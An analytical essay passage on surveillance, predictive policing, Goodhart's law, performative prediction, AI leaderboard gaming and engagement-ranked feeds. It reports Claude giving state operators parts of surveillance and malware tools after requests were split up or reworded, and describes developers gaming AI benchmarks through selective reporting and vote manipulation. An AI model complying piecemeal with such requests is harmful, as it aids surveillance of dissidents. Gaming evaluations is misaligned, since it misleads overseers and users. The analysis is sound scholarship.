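In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) had already looked for the effect in real records. They applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, then a leading product, to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm repeatedly selected areas where police had made many drug arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups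 used drugs at similar rates. When the researchers simulated police finding additional crime in the targeted areas, the algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime there.

This was a simulation, and PredPol said its product did not predict drug crime. Police discover most drug offences themselves, whereas victims usually report burglaries and car thefts, and those reports don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that including such reports weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Victims' reports are also biased. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used survey data from Bogotá to simulate a system trained only on these reports, and found that it overlooked places where victims were less likely to call the police.

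Field trials give a more favourable picture. Mohler and colleagues (2015) reported that patrols guided by an algorithm in Los Angeles reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols guided by human analysts had no significant effect. In a later study of the Los Angeles experiment, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference between the two methods in the racial make-up of those arrested. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol. Their comparison tests only whether the software was more biased than the analysts, who worked from much the same records.

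The Markup (2023) checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol's successor, Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Los Angeles had stopped using PredPol in 2020. There is a mathematical proof that a feedback loop can run away under certain rules, but researchers have not measured how far it did so in any city, partly because nobody has a complete record of the crimes that police never learned about.

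### What language models change

Language models make it easier to build surveillance software and to read what it collects. Anthropic found examples of both among the accounts it banned in 2026.

The consultant working for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on Mali's three mobile networks. It collects call records, texts and voice calls, recognises a speaker who changes SIM cards, flags people who use encryption, and infers secret meetings. It also matches people against the national biometric civil registry. Countries normally keep such registries to establish who their citizens are, and phone companies keep call records largely for billing. Lakana 360 combines the two sources so that an intelligence officer can request a dossier on any phone number.

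Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses some of these records. The consultant removed that requirement from the program's dossier writer and replaced it with an optional check that was off by default. The system could also keep the data indefinitely. Here one person removed the safeguard by editing software, whereas checks in American police departments often weaken through neglect.

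In Iran, two linked units used 16 Claude accounts to extend a shared case-management system called Arman. Each person's file held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab for "action". One unit, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition accounts. The other built a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected users' identities from social networks. A separate Iranian account was used to help design a platform that combined licence-plate recognition with phone identifier interception.

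The Chinese cases mostly involved analysis. One operator, whom Anthropic links to the Chinese government, compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians and followers of Falun Gong, noting scandals that officials could use as leverage. Anthropic says one unit that once needed many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. A state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for this work. Another operator, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur military units.

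Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. This fits the second step of function creep but is only partly reassuring, because a government that could afford to watch only a few hundred prominent dissidents may now be able to watch their readers too.

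Claude refused some of the work. The table sets its refusals beside the help it gave in the same cases.

| Case | Refused | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| Two linked Iranian units | Explicit profiling and propaganda requests | Many of the surveillance tools |
| Another Iranian developer | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Parts of malware and phishing pages, when the developer split up the work |
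| Chinese police academy student | A "stability maintenance" report, at first | After new prompts, guidance naming ten private citizens for "control" |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas | Scripts, live translation and profiles of vulnerable people |

A model can refuse most easily when the user states the purpose. Most components of a surveillance system have innocent uses. Hospitals also need software that links records by ID number, and delivery companies need to know when a phone enters an area. A model that judges each request separately will therefore help build a system it would refuse to build as a whole. But not every failure can be excused by ambiguity. A request to remove a warrant requirement from a national interception system is revealing by itself, and Anthropic acknowledges that in one of the Chinese cases Claude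 complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

Banning an account also comes too late to stop software that is already running. The Malian platform used other models on the customer's own computers, so the ban ended Claude's help with design and engineering but left the platform in operation. AL-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not disable it. Klein told Axios that some other users had switched to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. A developer has the most influence while someone is still building the system, so early detection is more valuable than a ban after delivery.

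### When the state is the customer

Anthropic banned the Malian consultant for breaking its rules. Its dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was over whether a supplier can set such rules for a government.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a "supply chain risk". He also barred military contractors from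 doing any business with it.

The department argued that elected leaders and the military, bound by law, should decide how to use their tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. An official also said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. The practical worry was that a restricted model might refuse to work during an operation. A milder version of this problem occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which should have been using a version with fewer restrictions.

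Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for AI surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". This is an argument about function creep. An agency may lawfully hold many separate collections of data, and a model that can easily combine them could reveal far more than lawmakers expected when they allowed each one. The civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported the company with a brief on how much data the department and other agencies already collect.

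The restrictions were weaker than either side's rhetoric suggested. Judge Rita Lin found in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that they were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, enforce the restrictions technically, or change or shut down a deployed model. The department therefore had little reason to fear remote interference. But Anthropic would probably not have known if the department had secretly broken the restrictions, so the public had little assurance that they would hold.

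Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In her March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin summarised the positions evenly. Anthropic said its product was not ready for these uses, and the department said a private company should not decide. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

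On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of risk the law covers. Lin's August ruling was still in effect then.

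On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, and another appeals court agreed in April to wait for the Washington ruling, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026).

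The department has a good point about accountability, because voters can't remove a company's executives. But "all lawful uses" protects only as much as the law does, and a supplier that objects risks losing business to competitors that don't. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the concerns it did.

### Apple's plan to scan phones

In the cases above, the new uses came after the system was in service. Apple's critics raised function creep before launch. In August 2021, the company announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The check had several stages:

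1. The phone would convert each photo into a short code, designed to stay the same if someone resized or cropped the image.
2. It would compare the code with a list derived from known abuse images, without revealing the result to the owner or to Apple.
3. If an account reached about 30 matches, Apple could decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching photos.
4. Apple's staff would review them and report confirmed cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

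Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Its critics worried more about the list of codes used to find matches. The phone compares codes without identifying what they represent, so anyone who could add one to the list could search for a protest poster or a leaked document. More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. Two Princeton researchers, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, said they had built a similar system and concluded that it was dangerous because a government could easily repurpose it for censorship.

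Apple answered that it would refuse such demands and would include only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. Requiring two countries would have made it harder to add an image secretly. But a government could still have passed a law ordering Apple to search for something else, and Apple could no longer have said that it lacked the technical means.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, the company repeated much of its critics' argument, writing that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". Since the system never launched, nobody knows whether a government would have made the demand or whether Apple would have resisted.

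Dropping the plan also meant giving up a way to detect abuse material. In 2020, Apple made 265 reports of suspected abuse material to the national centre, while Facebook made more than 20 million. People share far more on Facebook than they store in iCloud, but a gap that large suggests that Apple was missing a great deal. In 2024, a woman whose abuser had shared images of her sued Apple on behalf of thousands of other victims for abandoning the scanning.

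## How a metric changes behaviour

The officers who looked up former partners on plate readers knew they were breaking the rules, but people who follow the rules and try to score well by them can also cause harm. Their score is usually a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal people care about. For example, a school that wants educated children counts exam marks, and a video service that wants satisfied viewers counts the minutes they watch.

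Goodhart's law, as he first wrote it in 1975, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997.

Campbell's law describes how people respond to metrics. Campbell wrote that the more "any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores no longer measured what the pupils knew, and the pupils lost time they could have spent on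 other lessons.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Neither law explains why the relationship breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine someone who cares about a goal, *G*, but can observe only a metric, *M*, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold.

**Regressional** failure comes from random error and affects every imperfect metric. If *M* = *G* + error, picking the highest *M* also tends to pick large positive errors. For example, if ability and luck vary equally among entrants to a contest, those who score ten points above average are, on average, only five points above average in ability.

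Rankings of AI coding models show the effect. SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 software engineering tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined its results for 173 models, two of which tied for the lead with 79.2%. The researchers estimate that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that score. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

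**Extremal** failure occurs when a metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified may have developed a similar fault. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A higher score probably meant better programming among weaker models, but a model near the top may gain more from remembering the exact solution that a faulty test accepts than from programming better.

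*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, points out that the effect of a metric on behaviour is harder to anticipate than random error, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful. Pushing a metric too far may be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between metric and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely if very large gaps are fairly common.

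**Causal** failure occurs when someone raises the metric without changing whatever made it a useful measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. The website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ranks AI models by having people vote for the better of two models' anonymous answers. Its operators found that length and formatting influenced votes, and in August 2024 they began to adjust for both. Some small models, including GPT-4o mini, fell in the adjusted ranking.

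**Adversarial** failure requires another person with different goals, and is the closest of the four to Campbell's law. Google has long treated links to a page as a sign of quality, which gives website owners a reason to buy links. In 2011, *The New York Times* found thousands of paid links to the retailer J. C. Penney on unrelated sites, while the company ranked first for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding". Penney denied authorising the links, and Google moved the retailer's pages down in its search results.

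A designer needs to know which failure to expect, because the remedies differ. Testing models on more tasks reduces random error, but it does not prevent padding or bought links.

### What a bonus does to unmeasured work

A bonus can do damage even if the metric is accurate and nobody cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A simplified version of the paper's model, without risk or measurement error, shows when the critics would be right.

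A teacher puts effort *a* into exam skills and effort *c* into curiosity. The school measures *a* and pays *b* for each unit. It can't measure *c*, but the teacher cares about it and gets satisfaction worth *m* from each unit. Effort is tiring, and the number *g*, between 0 and 1, represents how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. The teacher chooses *a* and *c* to maximise reward minus cost:

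**ba + mc − ½(a² + c² + 2gac)**

At the best choice, a little more of either effort would bring in exactly as much as it costs:

**b = a + gc** and **m = c + ga**

The second equation gives *c* = *m* − *ga*. Putting this into the first gives *b* = *a*(1 − *g*²) + *gm*, and therefore:

**a = (b − gm) / (1 − g²)**

**c = (m − gb) / (1 − g²)**

A higher bonus *b* raises *a* and lowers *c*. The solution holds as long as neither effort is negative. In the table, *g* = 0.5, *m* = 1, and effort on curiosity is assumed to be worth three times as much to pupils as effort on exam skills.

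| Bonus rate (*b*) | Exam skills (*a*) | Curiosity (*c*) | Total effort | Bonus paid (*ba*) | Value to pupils (*a* + 3*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

When the school raises the bonus rate from 1 to 1.5, the teacher doubles measured effort and halves unmeasured effort. The teacher works harder overall, and the school pays three times as much in bonuses. The pupils are worse off, but a head teacher who looked only at exam results would think the scheme had succeeded.

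A higher bonus does harm when *g* × *v* is greater than 1, where *v* is the value of unmeasured effort relative to measured effort. In the table, the product is 1.5. If curiosity were worth only 1.5 times as much as exam skills, the product would be 0.75 and the same bonus would help. If the two tasks made each other easier, *g* would be negative and a bonus would increase effort on both.

In their fuller model, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even when part of the work can be measured well, provided that the unmeasured part is essential and the worker is willing to do some work without a bonus. They cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus for sales or profit. In the model, the difference arises because the owner has a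 stake in the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since franchisees and managers differ in other ways too.

### When people adapt to a model

Many AI systems classify people, who can respond by changing how they look to the system. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) treats this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and changes some of their features if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of changing them. The Jury wants a rule that remains accurate after the Contestant has responded.

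Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600, and applicants learn a trick that adds 20 points without making them more likely to repay. The lender can raise the cutoff to 620, which again keeps out people who would score below 600 without the trick. But a reliable borrower who would score 605 without it now has to use the trick too, or be turned down.

Predicting everyone's response is difficult. Hardt and colleagues proved that when the costs of changing features can take any form, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than similar alternatives. Operators therefore often wait for new data and retrain the model.

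Retraining doesn't always solve the problem, because the new model changes behaviour again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this cycle, which also occurs when nobody is trying to fool the model. A model θ is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest average error on *D*(θ), the data that results from deploying it. Retraining a stable model on that data would produce the same model.

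For example, a navigation app might predict each week how many minutes a side road will take, and drivers avoid the road if the prediction is high. The operator then retrains the app to predict the time the road actually took. In the table, the first prediction is 22 minutes. In both cases, a prediction of 20 minutes is stable, meaning that it would come true and retraining would not change it.

| Actual time after a prediction of θ minutes | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
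|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild response: 30 − 0.5θ | 19 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong response: 50 − 1.5θ | 17 | 24.5 | 13.3 | 30.1 |

Retraining approaches the stable prediction if the response is mild, but moves further from it each week if the response is strong. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, in general, retraining converges if the model's error function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point) and the data shifts only slightly when the model changes. The size of the shift allowed depends on the shape of the bowl. In this example, the limit is one minute of change in traffic for each minute of change in the prediction.

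If these conditions fail, there may be no stable model, or none that anyone can find efficiently. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a mixture of models can still be stable on average. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a related result, that retraining models partly on the output of earlier models converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

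A model can be stable without being good. For example, dividing police patrols in proportion to past records can preserve an old bias indefinitely. An operator who sees that a model has stopped changing still needs outside evidence that it is right.

### Gaming AI leaderboards

AI developers are in the Contestant's position when someone else ranks their models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) describes this as a reversal because developers adapt to an evaluation, instead of individuals adapting to a model. Customers and investors follow the rankings, and the differences between models are small. When Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, the top model on Arena beat the 20th-ranked model in only 58% of comparisons.

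The best-documented dispute concerns private testing. Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model and publish the score of the one they chose to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. To find out how much luck could affect a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

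Arena's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, and that any developer could test privately under a policy that had been public since March 2024. The operators estimated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that new votes would then remove the advantage. They also objected that Singh and colleagues' simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. This objection is fair. The simulated figures are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

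The overlapping margins are a weaker defence, because a developer that publishes the higher of two statistically indistinguishable scores is exploiting that uncertainty. If 27 identical versions each had a margin of about 21 points, as the two copies roughly did, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes would correct this, but perhaps only after the launch publicity. Arena's operators promised to mark scores as provisional after heavy private testing. Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

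Llama 4 is also the clearest case of selective reporting. Meta promoted the Arena score of a version tuned for conversation, which ranked second in April 2025. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

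The evidence about other developers is less direct. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and kept its funding secret until it announced strong results for its o3 model in December 2024. It had agreed only verbally not to train on the test. Outsiders had no way to check whether it kept that agreement, though none of this shows that it broke it.

Independent checks of benchmark results are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that for 98.2% of them, only one party had reported a result. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none.

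A developer can also try to improve its position by manipulating the vote. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested several methods on more than 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models:

- **Strategic voting.** A supporter works out which models wrote the anonymous answers, then votes for the favoured model or against its close rivals. With up to 10,000 added votes, this raised some models by as many as 20 places.
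- **Strategic prompting.** A supporter asks questions in an area where the favoured model excels, such as an unusual language, and then votes honestly.
- **Strategic nomination.** A developer enters copies of a model that usually beats a rival but loses to the favourite. Ten copies raised one model from 19th place to 4th.

Together, the methods could raise a model by up to 45 places. Gains of two or three places often required less than 2% of the votes. Fleisig and colleagues did not try this on a live ranking, where the operators might notice a sudden flood of votes. The results therefore show a weakness but not how often anyone exploits it.

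Hays and colleagues propose a defence against developers who submit near-identical versions of a model to get more chances at a high score. The developer must rank its entries in advance. If the votes put any of them in a different order, those entries all receive the lowest score among them. A copy that scores well by luck therefore can't raise the developer's result above the score of the version it ranked first.

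Perhaps the greater harm is in what developers choose to work on. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. Arena's operators reply that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. Still, the result fits the teacher model, which predicts a large gain on the measured task and little elsewhere.

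*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' results on benchmarks that leading developers publicise with their results on other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for the publicised tests or report them selectively. This is a good reason not to dismiss benchmark progress as a whole, but a comparison of averages could easily miss a special version of a model entered on one leaderboard, such as the one Meta entered.

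### Would it be better not to measure?

People also neglect goals when nobody measures them. In the teacher model, the teacher puts no effort into exam skills when the bonus rate is 0.5 or less. This is partly because the model assumes that the teacher cares only about curiosity, but real employees also favour the work they enjoy, and a manager without figures may reward friends. Removing a metric leaves people to follow their own motives, which may be better or worse than the incentives the metric created.

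Trials of bonuses for teachers have differed in whether pupils also improved on tests that did not count towards the bonus. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) found that bonuses improved pupils' results in maths and language, which counted, and also in science and social studies, which did not. In Kenya, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) found better results on the exams that determined teachers' prizes but not on other exams. The Kenyan teachers held more test-preparation sessions but did not attend school more often. If the trials had measured only the rewarded results, both schemes would have looked successful.

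A metric is most useful when the work it measures doesn't compete with unmeasured work for people's effort, when the people it judges can't easily manipulate it, and when someone also checks in another way whether the goal is being met. If two tasks compete, an employer can sometimes give them to different people, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, and pay a bonus only for the one that is easy to measure. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses keeping a metric secret, choosing it at random, combining several metrics, or specifying the metric only after the work is done. Each of these makes gaming harder, but secrecy also makes it harder for people to challenge an unfair score.

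A noisy metric can separate good from poor performers even when it can't identify the best. Xu and colleagues recommend that leaderboards correct scores for luck and group models whose order is uncertain. When they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, their method puts 13 of the 173 models in the top group. The method can't correct for problems that models saw in training, so a company choosing among the 13 would do better to test them on its own unpublished work than to buy whichever ranks first.

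## Recommendation systems: what engagement ranking rewards

Social media companies rank posts largely by engagement, measured by activity such as clicks, comments, watch time and return visits. This proxy affects what people see and what others decide to post.

### How a feed ranks posts

Platforms differ in the details, but ranking usually takes four steps:

1. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
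2. A model predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each post, such as liking it or commenting on it.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by this score and shows the highest first.

With two actions, the formula is:

**score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment)**

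In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment 15. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, and in post B a stranger sneers at people who holiday abroad.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 0.5% | 0.20 + 0.075 = 0.275 |
| Post B | 5% | 3% | 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50 |

Post B ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like post A. If a comment had a weight of 6, the posts would tie at 0.23, and at any lower weight post A would rank higher. More accurate predictions wouldn't change the ranking, because the model's predictions may already be right for both posts. The formula also gives an angry comment the same value as a kind one.

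X, formerly Twitter, uses a longer version of this formula. It released the code for its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of a later update, describes a system that gathers a few thousand candidates, makes about sixty predictions for each, selects 50 and shows 35. The weights are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report to the moderators.

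The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance that a user will report a post, the score falls by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like would add. Rare actions need large weights to affect the ranking.

The company can change these weights at any time. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. A reply therefore counted 54 times as much as a like, compared with ten times in the newer code.

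### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would reorganise its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the company also acted because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. The new scoring system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and up to 30 for a substantial comment. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or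 strangers.

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. People found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users surveyed by Facebook's data scientists that summer felt their feeds had got worse. Other staff found that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts, which the new system favoured.

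A team working on these problems proposed removing the boost given to posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did this for civic and health topics in spring 2020, after tests showed that the change reduced the spread of false content. When the team's leader, Anna Stepanov, proposed going further, she reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing but "wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the interactions metric, a condition that prevents a company from fixing any fault that materially raises its metric.

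Facebook later made some of the changes anyway. By September 2020, an emoji reaction earned between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook could not easily have given up ranking altogether. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes an internal presentation from May 2018, "Is Ranking Good?" Its author wrote that use of the site drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off. The author also argued that ranking makes friendship less meaningful, because people can add hundreds of near-strangers without having to read their posts, and that bad content then spreads farther through these connections. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

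The 2018 change's effect on politics is harder to establish. A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Nieman Lab reported that about fourteen months after the change, articles on abortion, religion and guns were doing well on Facebook and angry reactions dominated many pages. It added that such content might have risen even without the change.

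Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, looked for an effect in surveys from Italy and the United States. They compared changes in views after early 2018 between people who got political information online, particularly from Facebook, and other people. The online group became more likely to report extreme positions and showed more affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the other side). This comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. That is a strong assumption, especially in Italy, which held a bitter general election two months after the announcement.

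### The incentive to show provocative posts

People readily share attacks on their opponents. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on an analysis of nearly three million posts by news media and members of the US Congress. The analysis found that people shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own. This alone doesn't show that ranking promotes hostility, since users may have chosen to follow hostile accounts.

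Milli, Carroll and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

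The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much tweets in the chronological feed normally vary:

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 SD |
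| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

If anger followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD would move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile. The last row is the best evidence that the ranking was not just giving people what they wanted. Users valued the political tweets it selected less than those they would have seen in chronological order, even though Twitter had found in its own tests that ranking kept people on the site longer.

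Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar result on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. An engagement-based feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The researchers wrote their own engagement algorithm to resemble those of X and Meta, so the figures may not match what those companies' users see.

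Much of what engagement ranking promotes is harmless. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues compared the first 100 posts in users' ranked and chronological feeds (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Ranking raised the share of posts from entertainment accounts by about a fifth and the share from political activists by about a quarter, and cut the share from news organisations by more than half.

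Hostility may also increase engagement less than it seems to. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that strongly partisan or antidemocratic ones got no more than moderate ones. However, when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, users spent less time on those platforms, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). The two studies define bad content differently, and toxic posts aren't necessarily political.

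Even a small group of active users can change what everyone sees. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) models a ranked list of news items in which each click adds one point to an item's popularity. If the reader also "highlights" the item, with a like or share for example, it gets η extra points. When η is 100, one highlighted click outweighs 100 ordinary ones. In the model, people with extreme views highlight more often, so their favourite items rise, and readers with more moderate views then click on those items because they are near the top.

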